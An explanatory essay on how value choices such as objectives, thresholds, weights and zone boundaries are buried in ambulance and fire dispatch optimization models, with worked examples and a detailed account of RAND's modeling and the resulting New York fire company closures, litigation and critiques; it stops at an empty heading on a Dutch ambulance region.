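# How Value Tradeoffs Get Buried in the Objective Functions of Emergency Dispatch Optimizers

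## How a dispatch optimizer works and where value choices enter it

Emergency dispatch optimization uses mathematical models to decide where ambulances and fire companies wait for calls and which of them answers each call. Specialists in operations research, which applies mathematics to running organizations, have built such models since the 1960s. A typical program takes a map of where calls come from, a table of travel times and a number of vehicles, and searches for the plan with the best score. The formula for that score is the objective function. It might be the average response time, measured from a stated starting point (such as answering the call) until help arrives. It could also be the share of calls that an ambulance can reach within a set number of minutes, or the longest wait anywhere in the region.

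These goals conflict. Parking most of the fleet downtown shortens the average wait, because most calls come from there, but lengthens the wait for a farmer thirty kilometers out. Somebody has to choose between the goals, and Marianov and Serra warn in *New Trends in Public Facility Location Modeling* that public services have "no one overriding objective" to guide that choice. The choice then becomes a line of algebra or a single number that few of the people who wait for ambulances will ever see.

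### The decisions and the data

A model can make, or advise on, three decisions: location, dispatch and relocation. *Recent Advances in Emergency Medical Services Management* (Bélanger, Ruiz and Soriano, 2015) reviews the research on each. Location is the choice of where vehicles wait between calls, which rarely changes from week to week because it involves buildings and crew rosters. Dispatch is the choice of which vehicle answers a call, which must be made immediately. Relocation means moving idle vehicles to fill the gaps left by busy ones. *Realistic strategies for dynamic ambulance relocation* (Karpova, Villa and Vallada, 2025) points out that relocation doesn't enlarge the fleet, so covering one area takes coverage from another.

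Most services dispatch the nearest free ambulance, a policy called the closest-idle rule. The rule is easy to follow and gets the current patient the fastest help available, but it doesn't account for the next caller.

To prepare the optimizer's inputs, planners divide the region into zones and treat all of a zone's calls as coming from one demand point, often the zone's center. They estimate the travel time from every possible base to every demand point. They fix the size of the fleet, which Marianov and Serra describe as a proxy for the budget. More careful models also include the busy fraction, the chance that an ambulance is already out on a call when somebody needs it.

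Every input is an estimate, and some are crude. Karpova and colleagues list the usual shortcuts: straight-line distances in place of roads, whole zones reduced to single points, and simulations that discard a call if no ambulance is free. They think such shortcuts are one reason services distrust the results. They note that more than 40% of the papers presented at a European working group on health-service research between 1975 and 2009 came from collaborations with health organizations, but services put only 6% of the proposed models or tools into practice. A formula in a journal is therefore good evidence of what system designers consider a reasonable goal, but weak evidence of what any dispatcher does.

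### Five objectives and three bases

The goals can conflict even in a small invented example. One ambulance serves three zones, and the planner can station it at any of three bases. The cells under the zone names show travel times in minutes.

| | Centre (60% of calls) | East (25%) | Far (15%) | Average | Reached within 8 min | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 1 | 3 | 9 | 20 | 7.05 | 60% | 20 |
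| Base 2 | 7 | 8 | 18 | 8.9 | 85% | 18 |
| Base 3 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 10.3 | 0% | 12 |

The classic models share a few symbols. The letter i stands for a demand point and j for a possible base. The weight aᵢ is the number of calls or residents at point i, tᵢⱼ is the travel time from base j to point i, xⱼ is the number of ambulances at base j, and p is the fleet size. The sign Σ means "add up over all".

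**Minimum average response time.** Operations researchers call this the p-median problem:

minimize Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ tᵢⱼ zᵢⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ equals 1 if base j serves point i and 0 otherwise. Every solution must meet three constraints, even if doing so worsens the objective. Each point has exactly one base serving it (Σⱼ zᵢⱼ = 1), that base must have an ambulance (zᵢⱼ ≤ xⱼ), and the number of bases in use must equal the number of ambulances in the fleet (Σⱼ xⱼ = p). Dividing the objective's value by the total weight gives the average. For Base 1 that is 0.60 × 3 + 0.25 × 9 + 0.15 × 20 = 7.05 minutes. This is the lowest average of the three bases, despite the twenty-minute drive to Far, because Centre carries 60% of the weight and is only three minutes away.

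**Full coverage with the fewest stations.** Toregas, Swain and colleagues (1971), in *The Location of Emergency Service Facilities*, started from a threshold S, the number of minutes within which an arrival counts as on time. Write kᵢ for the number of ambulances stationed within S minutes of point i. The model is then:

minimize Σⱼ xⱼ, subject to kᵢ ≥ 1 for every i

With a threshold of 8 minutes, the example has no solution because no base is that close to Far. At 12 minutes, a single station at Base 3 is enough. At 18 minutes, Base 2 and Base 3 both satisfy the constraint, and the formula ranks them equally, even though the choice would matter to patients in Centre.

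Covering everyone takes many more sites than covering most people. *What You Should Know About Location Modeling* (Daskin, 2008) works through a national example with the 500 largest counties of the contiguous United States and a limit of 300 miles. Covering all the counties took 14 sites, while 7 sites covered 88.3% of the population. According to Daskin, half the sites typically provide 80% to 90% of the coverage.

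**Maximal coverage.** For planners who cannot afford the full set of stations, Church and ReVelle, in *The Maximal Covering Location Problem*, proposed in 1974 to fix the fleet and reach as many people as possible:

maximize Σᵢ aᵢ yᵢ, subject to yᵢ ≤ kᵢ for every i and Σⱼ xⱼ = p

The variable yᵢ is 1 if point i has an ambulance within the threshold and 0 otherwise. Coverage is the share of calls or residents at points where yᵢ is 1. With an 8-minute threshold, Base 2 has the highest coverage, at 85%. Its seven-minute drive to Centre scores the same as Base 1's three-minute drive because the formula counts only whether a drive is within the threshold. Base 3 scores zero, although nobody it serves waits longer than 12 minutes. Models of this family are the most common in the ambulance literature, according to *Modeling Uncertainty for the Double Standard Model Using a Fuzzy Inference System*,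 a 2018 paper.

Church and ReVelle wrote that a private firm can estimate its costs and minimize them, but public goals are hard to measure directly, so modelers look for "some surrogate measure with which the decision maker may be comfortable". They openly proposed coverage as a third surrogate, alongside total travel time and worst-case travel time.

**Minimum worst case.** The p-center problem adds a single number, W, for the response time of the worst-served point:

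minimize W, subject to Σⱼ tᵢⱼ zᵢⱼ ≤ W for every i

The p-median constraints also apply here. This version omits the weights aᵢ, so a hamlet counts as much as a city center. Base 3 is the best choice under this objective, at 12 minutes, but it also has the longest average wait because 85% of callers wait ten minutes.

**Expected coverage with busy vehicles.** All four formulas above assume that the ambulance is sitting at its base when the call comes in. In 1983 Daskin dropped that assumption. If each ambulance is busy a fraction q of the time, independently of the others, then all kᵢ ambulances near point i are busy at once with probability q multiplied by itself kᵢ times. The model becomes:

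maximize Σᵢ aᵢ (1 − q^kᵢ), subject to Σⱼ xⱼ = p

This seemingly technical repair can change who gets an ambulance. Suppose the service in the example has one ambulance at Base 2, buys another, and can also use a Base 4 that reaches only Far within 8 minutes. Plain maximal coverage places the new ambulance at Base 4, which brings coverage to 100%. If q is 0.3, however, splitting the two ambulances gives an expected coverage of 70%, while keeping both at Base 2 gives 0.85 × (1 − 0.09), or 77%. The optimizer therefore places both at Base 2 and leaves Far uncovered, as it does whenever q exceeds about 0.18.

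Part of that result comes from a simplification in Daskin's model, which assumes that every ambulance is busy for the same fraction of the time, wherever it is stationed. An ambulance in Far would probably be idle more often than one near Centre. Bélanger and colleagues cite later work by Batta and others, which found that such assumptions generally fail in practice and can make actual performance differ greatly from predictions. *Supporting Fair and Efficient Emergency Medical Services in a Large Heterogeneous Region*, a 2024 study, describes a cruder way to allow for busy vehicles, which is to minimize the largest distance from any zone to its second-closest ambulance.

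### Combining goals, and the plans a weighted sum skips

A planner who cares about both the average and the worst case can put them into one formula:

minimize (average response time) + λ × (worst case)

The trade-off parameter λ sets how much of one goal the planner gives up for another. With a λ of 0.2, the planner accepts up to 0.2 minutes more on everybody's average to take a minute off the worst case. Base 1 scores 7.05 + 20λ and Base 3 scores 10.3 + 12λ. The scores are equal when 8λ = 3.25, or at a λ of about 0.41. The optimizer picks Base 1 below that value and Base 3 above it.

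No value of λ gives Base 2 the best score, because it beats Base 1 only if λ is above 0.925 and beats Base 3 only if λ is below about 0.23. Base 2 is still a reasonable choice, since its average is better than Base 3's and its worst case is better than Base 1's. All three bases lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of plans in which no goal can improve without another getting worse. But Base 2 lies in a dent in that frontier, and plans there never get the best weighted sum, whatever the weights.

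Real problems have many compromises that no weighting can select. With ten sites for the 500 counties, Daskin found 38 plans on the frontier between average and maximum distance, but only 9 lie on its outer edge, where some weighting could select them. A modeler who combines goals with weights therefore rules out the other 29 before anyone has argued about what the weights should be. A modeler can reach such compromises with a constraint instead. For example, minimizing the average wait on the condition that nobody waits longer than 18 minutes selects Base 2.

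The same county data suggest that the three-base example exaggerates the harm of compromising. Daskin's plan with the smallest maximum distance, 373 miles, has an average distance 63% above the lowest possible. But compared with the plan that minimizes the average, an intermediate plan cuts the maximum by nearly 27% and adds less than 10% to the average. These percentages describe distances between counties and do not carry over to ambulances, but the general pattern probably does. Daskin writes that the best plan for one objective tends to do poorly on the others, and that good compromises can often be found.

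### Sending and moving vehicles

So far we have only considered where an ambulance waits. Dispatch adds a conflict between the patient on the line and the patients who have not called yet.

Suppose one ambulance is at Base 1, another is at Base 3, and a call comes from East. The closest-idle rule sends the ambulance from Base 1, which arrives in 9 minutes, rather than the one from Base 3, which would take 10. But the next caller would then wait an average of 10.3 minutes, compared with 7.05 if Base 3 were empty instead. If the chance of another call before the first ambulance is free again exceeds roughly 31% (1 divided by 3.25), sending the farther ambulance lowers the expected total wait. The patient in East waits a minute longer. Centre gets most of the benefit, while people in Far are worse off because their nearest remaining ambulance is 20 minutes away instead of 12.

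The standard tool for such problems is the Markov decision process, a model of repeated decisions in which each choice changes the situation the next one faces. It consists of a state (where each ambulance is, which calls are open, what time it is), the decisions available in that state, the odds of what happens afterwards, and a cost for each step. The best policy solves this equation:

V(s) = minimum over x of { c(s, x) + γ × E[V(s′)] }

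V(s) is the lowest expected total cost from state s onward, x is the decision, c(s, x) is its immediate cost, and s′ is the state that follows, which depends partly on chance. E is the probability-weighted average over the possible next states. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later costs count for less. Systems that learn by trial and error often maximize a score, called a reward function, instead of minimizing a cost.

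The value choice is mainly in the cost, c. Bélanger and colleagues describe two models that use this same method but define the cost differently. Maxwell and others, using data from Edmonton, Canada, assigned a cost of 1 to every urgent call that an ambulance reached after the threshold and 0 to the rest, so arriving one minute late counts the same as arriving thirty minutes late. Schmid, using data from Vienna, used the response time itself as the cost. Maxwell's policy improved performance by about 4% compared with always returning ambulances to their home bases. Schmid's policy cut the average response time by 13% compared with dispatching the closest idle ambulance and always returning ambulances to their home bases. These percentages measure different things, so they shouldn't be used to rank the models. The discount factor is also a value choice, though a small one. Modelers often include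 it to keep an infinite sum finite, but it also makes a patient this evening count slightly less than a patient now.

Whether departing from the closest-idle rule is worthwhile depends on the goal. Bélanger and colleagues also report a model by Toro-Diaz and others for choosing bases and dispatch rules together. In that model, the closest-idle rule was enough to achieve both the shortest response times and the highest coverage, and other rules helped only on further measures such as fairness.

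### Where a value choice can sit

A value choice can enter the three-base example in six places: the objective, the threshold, the weights, the constraints, the zone boundaries and the moment the clock starts. Changing any of them can change which base ranks best.

The objective is the most visible of these value choices. Average response time, coverage within 8 minutes and worst-case response time each favor a different base. Since the 1970s, researchers have added survival curves (formulas that give the chance of survival for each response time), measures of envy between neighborhoods, the Gini coefficient of inequality, and rules that put the worst-off first. They have not agreed on which objective to use. Aringhieri, Bruni and colleagues (2016), in *Emergency Medical Services and beyond*, found no general consensus on an equity measure, a formula that scores how evenly service is spread.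 They also observe that maximizing expected coverage draws ambulances toward densely populated areas. The older dispute between coverage and average response time was still open in 2021, when Jánošíková, Jankovič and colleagues compared models in *Coverage versus response time objectives in ambulance location* to learn which criterion helps patients most.

The threshold gets less attention but can matter just as much. Base 2 alone has the highest coverage only if the threshold is at least 8 minutes and below 9. At 9 minutes it ties with Base 1. At 12 minutes, with vehicles driving at the same speeds, Base 3's coverage rises from zero to 100%, while the other two cover 85%.

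The same reversal appears in a simulation of the ambulance service around Rieti, in central Italy. *A Realistic Discrete Event Simulation model for Ambulance Location and Deployment* (De Santis, Iannazzo and colleagues, 2026) compares the present plan with eight alternatives at response-time thresholds from 10 to 60 minutes. The eighth alternative reaches 27.1% of urgent calls within 10 minutes, against 21.9% today. By 40 minutes the two plans are level. At 60 minutes the alternative is slightly behind, at 98.8% against 99.1%, so about 1.2% of urgent calls would wait more than an hour, up from about 0.9%. A manager with a 10-minute target would adopt the alternative, but one worried about the longest waits would have a reason not to.

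Modelers usually get the threshold from someone else. *Set-Covering Problems*, a textbook chapter hosted by MIT, begins by assuming that "an unambiguous threshold of performance" already exists. *Statewide Ambulance Coverage of a Mixed Region of Urban, Rural and Frontier* mapped an American state in 2021 where legislators had set the threshold, with different limits for urban, rural and frontier areas. Elsewhere it comes from a national target.

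The weight aᵢ sets how much each zone's minutes count in the average. If aᵢ is the number of calls, zones with frequent calls get more service. If it is the number of residents, suburbs with many residents but few calls gain. Karpova and colleagues counted only residents over 60, because older people are the main users of emergency services. This is a sensible way to forecast demand, and it also gives priority to neighborhoods where older people live. In the example, Base 3 replaces Base 1 as the base with the lowest average only if a call from Far is weighted about 3.7 times as much as any other call. If every zone has equal weight regardless of size, the two bases tie at 10.67 minutes.

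Constraints impose value choices more rigidly, because the optimizer cannot trade them against other goals. Church and ReVelle added one to their own model for the sake of "some degree of equity", requiring everyone to be within a second, longer distance of a station. They tested it on a network of 640 people and five stations. Without the constraint, 609 people were within 10 distance units of a station and 12 were beyond 15. Bringing those 12 within 15 meant that at most 354 people could be within 10, so 255 people lost the closer service, about 21 for each person the rule protected. Reasonable people could defend either plan, but it is unusual for researchers to report the tradeoff. The double standard model, which Gendreau and others published in 1997 and researchers have since applied in Canada, Austria and Belgium, requires a set share of the population to be within a short distance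 limit and everyone to be within a longer one. Subject to those two constraints, it maximizes the number of people who have two ambulances nearby.

Zone boundaries can hide long waits. Suppose the planner merges East and Far into one zone and measures travel times to a point in East, where most of the merged zone's calls originate. The worst-case times for the three bases become 9, 8 and 10 minutes, so the measure that favored Base 3 now favors Base 2. People in Far still wait 18 minutes for an ambulance from Base 2, but the model no longer includes that time. Labels on zones can have a similar effect. Much of the fairness research that Aringhieri and colleagues reviewed classifies zones as urban or rural and measures fairness by the coverage of the rural ones, so a village labeled urban is left out of the score.

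The times in the example are driving times, so they leave out the time it takes to answer the phone, work out how urgent the call is, alert a crew and get the crew to the vehicle. Drawing on a review of the field, De Santis and colleagues report that 66% of the studies set the time for assessing the call to zero or never mentioned it, and 78% ignored the crew's preparation. They warn that such omissions can make relocation strategies look considerably better than they are. A constant delay does not change which base has the best average or the best worst case, since it adds the same number of minutes to every plan, but it can change coverage. If the clock starts when the phone rings instead of when the ambulance leaves, and this adds two minutes to each trip while the threshold stays at 8 minutes, Base 1 still reaches 60% of calls on time, but Base 2 falls from 85% to zero.

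## New York City's fire companies: a trade-off parameter and a series of closures

Much of the modeling that planners later applied to ambulances began with fire engines in New York City. In January 1968 a team from the RAND Corporation, a research organization that had worked mainly for the US military, started a project with the city's fire department. The team found almost no earlier work to build on. By the time the project ended in September 1975, it had developed a simulation of the department's operations, a law relating travel distance to the number of fire companies, an algorithm for moving idle companies into gaps in coverage, and models for deciding how many companies each area should have and where. Green and Kolesar (2004), in *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science*, follow these tools into other cities and services. RAND's New York institute also helped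 pay for a queueing model that planners later used to deploy ambulances in Boston. Green and Kolesar's account is friendly, since Kolesar belonged to the RAND team.

New York also acted on the results, which sets this case apart from most of the ambulance literature. Between 1963 and 1968, fire alarms rose from 116,000 to 227,000 a year, while the department's resources stayed almost constant. A fire company is a crew with its vehicle, either an engine that pumps water or a ladder truck. Some companies answered more than 8,000 alarms a year. Then the city ran short of money and began asking where to remove companies instead of where to add them.

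### Response time in place of lives and property

Nobody in 1968 could calculate how many deaths a new firehouse would prevent, so the team scored plans by response time. In *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies* (1975), Edward Ignall and other team members presumed that shorter response times would mean fewer deaths and less damage, "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown". Thomson (2012), a fire research consultant, quotes this premise in the trade magazine *Fire Engineering*.

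The presumption is fair for comparing two plans that differ only in where companies are located. It works less well when the number of trucks sent or the size of their crews also changes, because the first truck's arrival time doesn't measure either. Both changed in New York. According to Judge Stewart (1972), in *Maye v. Lindsay*, a lawsuit over the first closures, the department cut its standard first response in August 1972 from three engines and two ladder trucks to two of each. Thomson writes that in 1975 it reduced engine crews from five firefighters to four and ladder crews from six to five.

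The institute did look for the missing link between response distance and fire damage. RAND's *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977) drew on 115,000 structural fires in the city between 1968 and 1970. The researchers estimated that only 3% to 7% of them were already serious at dispatch, meaning that more than 15% of the building's contents had burned. Most fires, then, either were at a stage where a crew's arrival could still matter or would never have become serious. But the study, subtitled "Initial Findings", came out two years after the project had ended, so the main closure decisions were made without it.

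### The square root law

Kolesar had spent days in a room papered with maps of firehouses and fires, working out the effects of each proposal by hand, and wondered aloud why no general law could do the job. Edward Blum, who led the project, answered at once that distance is the square root of area. If n companies share a region of area A, each covers a patch of size A/n, and the width of a patch grows with the square root of its size. Average response distance D is therefore roughly:

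D = c × √(A/n)

Here c is a constant for the region, and n is the number of companies free to respond. Kolesar and Blum (1973), in *Square Root Laws for the Fire Engine Response Distances*, checked the law against theoretical models, simulation data and field measurements.

Suppose two regions of equal size, Busy and Quiet, have 16 and 4 fire companies, and the average travel distance in each is 2/√n miles, where n is the number of companies. The average is then 0.5 miles in Busy and 1 mile in Quiet. Closing one company adds about 87 feet to the average trip in Busy and about 817 feet in Quiet. By this measure, closures appear to do less harm where companies are already close together.

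The team ran a field experiment to work out how travel time depends on distance. The firefighters' union resisted, and some stopwatches were thrown against the firehouse wall. Kolesar and colleagues published the results in *Determining the Relation between Fire Engine Travel Times and Travel Distances* in 1975. In their model, an engine accelerates at rate a until it reaches cruising speed v. Travel time over a distance D is 2√(D/a) for short trips and v/a + D/v for longer ones. They found that local traffic and the hour of day had only minor effects on average speed, a finding that critics later ridiculed.

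### What Rider's parameter trades

Kenneth Rider, another member of the team, used the square root law to work out how a city should divide its fire companies among regions. *Introduction to a method for the allocation of fire companies* (Rider, 1975) describes the answer as a compromise between covering all regions equally and minimizing the city's total fire risk. The full version, *A Parametric Model for the Allocation of Fire Companies* (1976), includes a trade-off parameter in its objective function. At one end of the parameter's range, the optimizer minimizes the citywide average travel time, and at the other end it equalizes average travel times across regions.

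A simple formula with the same two ends, offered as an illustration and not as Rider's own equation, is:

minimize Σᵣ fᵣ × (Tᵣ)^β

Here r is a region, fᵣ is its number of fires, and Tᵣ is its average travel time. When β is 1, the formula adds up the travel times to all fires, so minimizing it minimizes the citywide average. As β rises, regions with long travel times dominate the sum, and the optimizer moves companies to them until the regional averages are equal.

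Suppose Busy has eight times as many fires as Quiet, the two share 20 companies, and travel time is proportional to distance.

| β | Companies in Busy | Companies in Quiet | Average distance, Busy | Average distance, Quiet | Average over all fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 4 | 0.50 miles | 1.00 miles | 0.56 miles |
| 4 | 13 | 7 | 0.55 miles | 0.76 miles | 0.58 miles |
| Very large | 10 | 10 | 0.63 miles | 0.63 miles | 0.63 miles |

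The middle row is the kind of compromise that Daskin found in the county data. Quiet's average falls by 24%, while the citywide average rises by only 4%. Full equality requires a larger sacrifice, making Busy's trips 26% longer than in the first row. At that end of the range, each region gets companies in proportion to its area, regardless of how many fires it has. If poor neighborhoods have most of the fires, equalizing response times takes companies away from them, even though it sounds like the generous option.

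Rider wanted to spare officials from picking an objective in advance. They could run the model across the parameter's whole range, look at the allocations and choose one. Officials in Jersey City, New Jersey, and Tacoma, Washington, used the model. RAND's *A Parametric Model for the Allocation of Fire Companies* (1974), a summary for city administrators, recommended it as an inexpensive first step and warned that it could not evaluate specific sites.

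Rider compared the model's allocations with New York's actual allocation of fire companies and found that one value of the parameter came close to reproducing it. No chief had ever chosen that value, which reflected a balance between speed and equality that had resulted from decades of decisions about individual firehouses. Expressing the balance as a number made it possible to debate, but the match doesn't show that the balance was a good one.

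### The rule that chose the closures

The closures followed a separate rule. The team looked for regions with favorable response times, where the city could remove a company and still leave response times "as good as or better than other regions of the same hazard", in the words of the 1975 article that Thomson quotes.

John O'Hagan, who rose from fire chief to commissioner in 1973, described the procedure in a 1974 affidavit, and Judge Cannella (1974) reproduced the key passage in *Towns v. Beame*. The department had divided the city into 21 regions of seven hazard types, according to their basic hazards and pattern of alarms. It used a RAND allocation model to find areas whose average response time was disproportionately low for their type. It then chose companies to close in those areas after calculating the effect on distances, response times and workload, and only where neighboring companies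 had spare capacity.

The rule tended to select densely served areas with many fires, even though it looks even-handed and its hazard types prevented crude comparisons between tenement districts and suburbs. Fire departments put companies where the fires are, so response times there are short. The square root law predicts that closing one company among many will lengthen response times only slightly, and spare capacity nearby is easiest to find where firehouses are close together. Under the rule, a short response time counted as room to cut, even if the department had deliberately shortened it because the district had so many fires.

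Much also depended on how the analysts defined the hazard types, since dividing 21 regions among seven types leaves an average of only three regions to compare within each type. If they had put Busy and Quiet in the same type, a rule that always cuts where the average is lowest would take the next twelve companies from Busy before taking any from Quiet. The lowest-average objective would take about four companies from Busy for each one from Quiet.

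Alarms peaked in the evening, but the city kept the same number of companies on duty around the clock. The RAND team proposed several ways to match staffing to demand, but according to Green and Kolesar, the firefighters' union defeated them all. Because of this constraint from outside the model, closing a company removed it during the evening peak as well as in quieter hours.

### Counting the lost companies

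The opposing accounts disagree even about how many companies the city lost. The most persistent critics are Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, epidemiologists who obtained RAND's fire reports in 1973 and restated their case in *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (2017). Catherine O'Hagan Wolfe defends the fire chief in *Instances of Errors, Misrepresentations, Speculation and Analytic Deficiencies*, a long rebuttal of a book that blamed him. She is evidently a relative of his, since she shares his surname and writes about his devotion to the fire service from the family's point of view.

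| Period | Count | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| November 1972 | 6 of 375 companies disbanded, 7 moved | *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies* |
| Up to 1978 | 24 company locations closed, 10 companies permanently disbanded | Green and Kolesar |
| 1972 to 1975 | 35 companies cut | The Wallaces, as Thomson reports |
| 1965 to 1977 | 28 companies disbanded, 23 opened | Wolfe |

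Some of the gap comes from definitions. When the department disbanded a company and used its crew to form another a few blocks away, an administrator would call it a redeployment, even though the neighbors had lost an engine from their firehouse. Wolfe also leaves out "special units" such as squads, of which the department disbanded 45 and opened 25. Green and Kolesar's figure of 10 is hard to reconcile with the other figures, because the six disbandments of 1972 and the eight closures ordered in November 1974 add up to 14. They may have left out the first round, or companies that the department later revived.

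The starting year matters more, because Wolfe's count begins in 1965, before the department expanded to meet the surge in alarms, so the additions of the late 1960s offset the cuts of the 1970s. On that count the Bronx gained ten companies and lost five, while Manhattan gained two and lost nine. (Her borough figures for openings add up to 21, not 23.) A count that starts in 1972 covers only the decline. It is probably closer to what a Bronx family noticed in 1975, but the count from 1965 is relevant to the charge that the city set out to abandon such families.

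### Did the closures cause the fires?

By 1978 the Wallaces had concluded that cuts to fire companies had triggered an epidemic of fires. In their account, fires and abandoned buildings spread through poor neighborhoods like a contagious disease, each leading to more of the other. The city had been containing the spread by adding companies, and in 1970 Charles Kirby, the division chief in the South Bronx, reported that these additions would absorb much of the expected rise in fires. The department then removed companies, mostly from areas with many fires. If fire does spread this way, a modest loss of firefighting capacity could do far more damage than the extra seconds of travel would suggest.

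They also attacked the objective. Thomson quotes their complaint that RAND designed the service around calculated travel times when it could have used records of deaths, injuries, damage, workload and the availability of companies. This criticism holds even for a reader who doubts the epidemic. A second engine in a busy firehouse barely changes the daily average response time, but it matters when the first engine is already out. Wolfe quotes a 1974 RAND report that put about half the Bronx's companies out on calls on a typical summer evening. In the invented example, if 8 of Busy's 16 companies are out, losing one of the remaining 8 adds about 258 feet to the average trip, three times as much as when all 16 are free.

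Joe Flood brought the case to a wider public in *The Fires* (2010). As Wolfe quotes it, the book concentrates on twelve "second sections", extra companies that the department had added to overworked firehouses in poor neighborhoods from 1967 onward. After Engine 46 in the Bronx lost its second section, the number of actual fires it fought rose 40% that year and 90% over five years. Flood also questioned the travel-time data, which came disproportionately from Manhattan, excluded engines, and covered only trips that began at the firehouse. He wrote that some firefighters sabotaged the recording, and he quoted an aide who remembered O'Hagan ordering model runs repeated when he disliked the result.

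The RAND team explained the second sections differently. When Engine 85 joined Engine 82 in the South Bronx in 1967, the department expected the older company's workload to halve, but in 1968 the two were the busiest engines in the city. Dispatchers had orders to send three engines and two ladder trucks to every alarm if they were available, but on busy nights an alarm might get only one engine. The new company filled out these responses, often at trash fires and false alarms. So the team proposed sending fewer companies at first to alarms that were probably minor. Flood objected that Engine 85 also fought real fires when it filled out a response. Wolfe agrees that this was real work, but argues that a trash fire and a tenement fire both count as one "worker" in the statistics he used.

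In 1980 the dispute reached the journal that had published much of the RAND work. The Wallaces' *Rand-HUD Fire Models* questioned the modelers' professional responsibility and competence. Jan Chaiken and other team members answered in *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models*. They objected that the Wallaces were using a paper that barely mentioned New York as an occasion to repeat allegations they had made for more than three years. The record favors the team on one technical point. Ignall and his colleagues used simulations to test simpler formulas, but they also tested the travel-time formulas against real trips. The Wallaces had claimed that RAND validated its models only against another model, the simulation.

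In her reply, Wolfe counts seven of Flood's twelve second sections that really closed and five that the department moved within the same borough, four of them by no more than three-quarters of a mile. She notes that civilian fire deaths peaked at 310 in 1970, when the force was also at its largest, and had fallen to 245 by 1975, when it had about 2,800 fewer firefighters. She also cites a study that found 5.4 deaths per thousand structural fires from 1972 to 1978, down from 6.1 between 1958 and 1971.

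These figures count against the claim that firefighting collapsed, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the closures caused more fires. If the cuts led to more fires, deaths per fire could fall simply because deaths were divided by a larger number. The annual totals are also consistent with both accounts. Structural fires in the Bronx rose from 10,937 in 1969 to 13,996 in 1976, then dropped to 10,054 in 1978. Wolfe's side can argue that fires declined without a return to the old fire service, while the Wallaces' side can attribute the decline to a lack of remaining buildings and people, since the borough lost nearly 303,000 residents during the decade.

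Closing a company lengthens the trip to the fires it used to reach first, and the square root law gives a decent estimate of how much. Some of the closures were in places with many fires, and a few of those fires probably did more harm as a result, although no one has reliably estimated how much. But alarms had nearly doubled by 1968, four years before the first round of closures, so the closures did not start the wave of fires. Finding out whether they made it much worse would require comparing neighborhoods that lost companies with neighborhoods that had similar fires beforehand but kept theirs, which can't be done with totals for a city or borough.

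### The closures in court

The firefighters' union and residents went to federal court twice, and the city won both times, partly with the help of its analysis. Michael Maye, the union's president, sued as an individual in November 1972, five days before the city was due to disband six companies and move seven. Two of the six and five of the seven were in what the court called "ghetto areas". Harlem, the South Bronx and Bedford-Stuyvesant would lose five of their 72 engines, or 7%, while the city as a whole was disbanding fewer than 2% of its fire units.

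Stewart refused to stop the plan. He found that the plaintiffs had raised a substantial constitutional question about equal protection, but that most of their statistics concerned whether existing fire protection was adequate and gave little evidence of what these particular moves would do. Only the department had an analysis of the redeployment.

In the second case, *Towns v. Beame*, Judge Cannella examined the method in more detail. He ruled on December 13, 1974, the day before eight companies were due to close. He doubted the plaintiffs' evidence that seven of the eight areas had mostly minority residents, but accepted it for the sake of argument and held that it required the city to show a racially neutral reason. The city produced O'Hagan's affidavit, a chief's testimony and a set of RAND reports. Cannella concluded that the choice of companies rested on "neutral, non-racial, scientific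 and empirical data", and called the location of the closures a "fortuitous circumstance".

Cannella ruled on whether the department had selected companies by race, and he had good reason, on the evidence before him, to find that it had not. He did not examine why short response times should count as surplus, or what would have happened under a rule that gave more weight to the number of fires. He regarded such questions as policy for elected officials. He also quoted an earlier decision under which a city meets its constitutional duty by providing "equal input", even if the results are unequal, though he found no need to apply it. Equal input is a different definition of fairness from equal response times. In the affidavit, O'Hagan had described the choices as "objective analysis and sound fire protection principles".

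Green and Kolesar say that the strong analytic basis of the closures helped defeat the lawsuits. Analysis had less influence in Trenton, New Jersey. According to Arthur Swersey in *Improving Fire Department Productivity*, a study showed that the city could cut the number of fire companies and improve protection at the same time, but the mayor dropped the plan at the last moment because it was an election year.

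### The lists of 2003 and 2011

Mayor Michael Bloomberg closed six more engine companies in 2003, with the help of a siting model that the RAND team had developed in 1975. The model estimates the response time to every alarm box in a region. Green and Kolesar interviewed the department's planners around 2003 and found that the software could no longer weight those times by how often each box raised an alarm. The change was not deliberate, and nobody on the staff understood the old code well enough to reverse it. The program counted a box that hardly ever raised an alarm as heavily as one in constant use, so the analysts corrected the output by hand.

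The predictions for each company became public because local politicians sued, and Judge Starkey (2003) listed them in *Matter of Markowitz v Bloomberg*. At Engine 212 in Greenpoint, Brooklyn, the average time for the first engine to arrive would rise from 3 minutes 9 seconds to 4 minutes 21. At Engine 36 in East Harlem it would rise by 33 seconds, the smallest increase of the six. Averaged over the six areas, the first engine would arrive about 56 seconds later. But these were 6 of the city's 203 engine companies, and if each handled a typical share of alarms, the citywide average would rise by less than 2 seconds. Starkey upheld the decisions, except that the notice about Engine 261 in Queens was faulty.

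Gotham Gazette reported later that year that response times had risen in five of the six communities. The fire commissioner told the City Council that three months of data confirmed the model's prediction of no material deterioration. Both statements can be true, because the model had predicted slower responses and the department called a slowdown "material" only if it was greater than the department considered acceptable.

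In May 2011 the department listed another 20 companies for closure. It based the list on the average response times of the first and second companies to arrive, the number of fires in occupied buildings that each company handled, and its total runs. Thomson mapped these 20 and the six from 2003 against the city's fires and medical calls from 2002 to 2010. She found that 21 of the 26 were in or next to the areas with the most incidents, though her conclusion says "at least 20". In census tracts with more serious fires than average, 22% of residents were poor, compared with 14% elsewhere.

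Her explanation is that areas with short response times and areas with heavy losses are largely the same. In good years the city adds companies where fires are frequent, which shortens response times there. In bad years it looks for companies to close where response times are short, so it picks those same companies.

The map has limits as evidence. Thomson's article is on the website of the fire officers' union, which had an interest in the outcome. She also doesn't report what share of all the city's companies lie in or next to high-incident areas. If most do, a list drawn at random would have looked similar. The overlap shows who would bear the cuts, but not that the criteria made those areas more likely to lose companies.

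Thomson wants the department to protect companies first where incidents occur, and only then where responses are slow. That order would put some areas with slow responses at a disadvantage. Engine 233 in Brooklyn and Engine 306 in Queens were both on the 2011 list. In the area around Engine 233, 21.3% of responses to serious fires took longer than four minutes, compared with 72.7% in the district around Engine 306.

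## A Dutch ambulance region: fewer late arrivals, longer average waits

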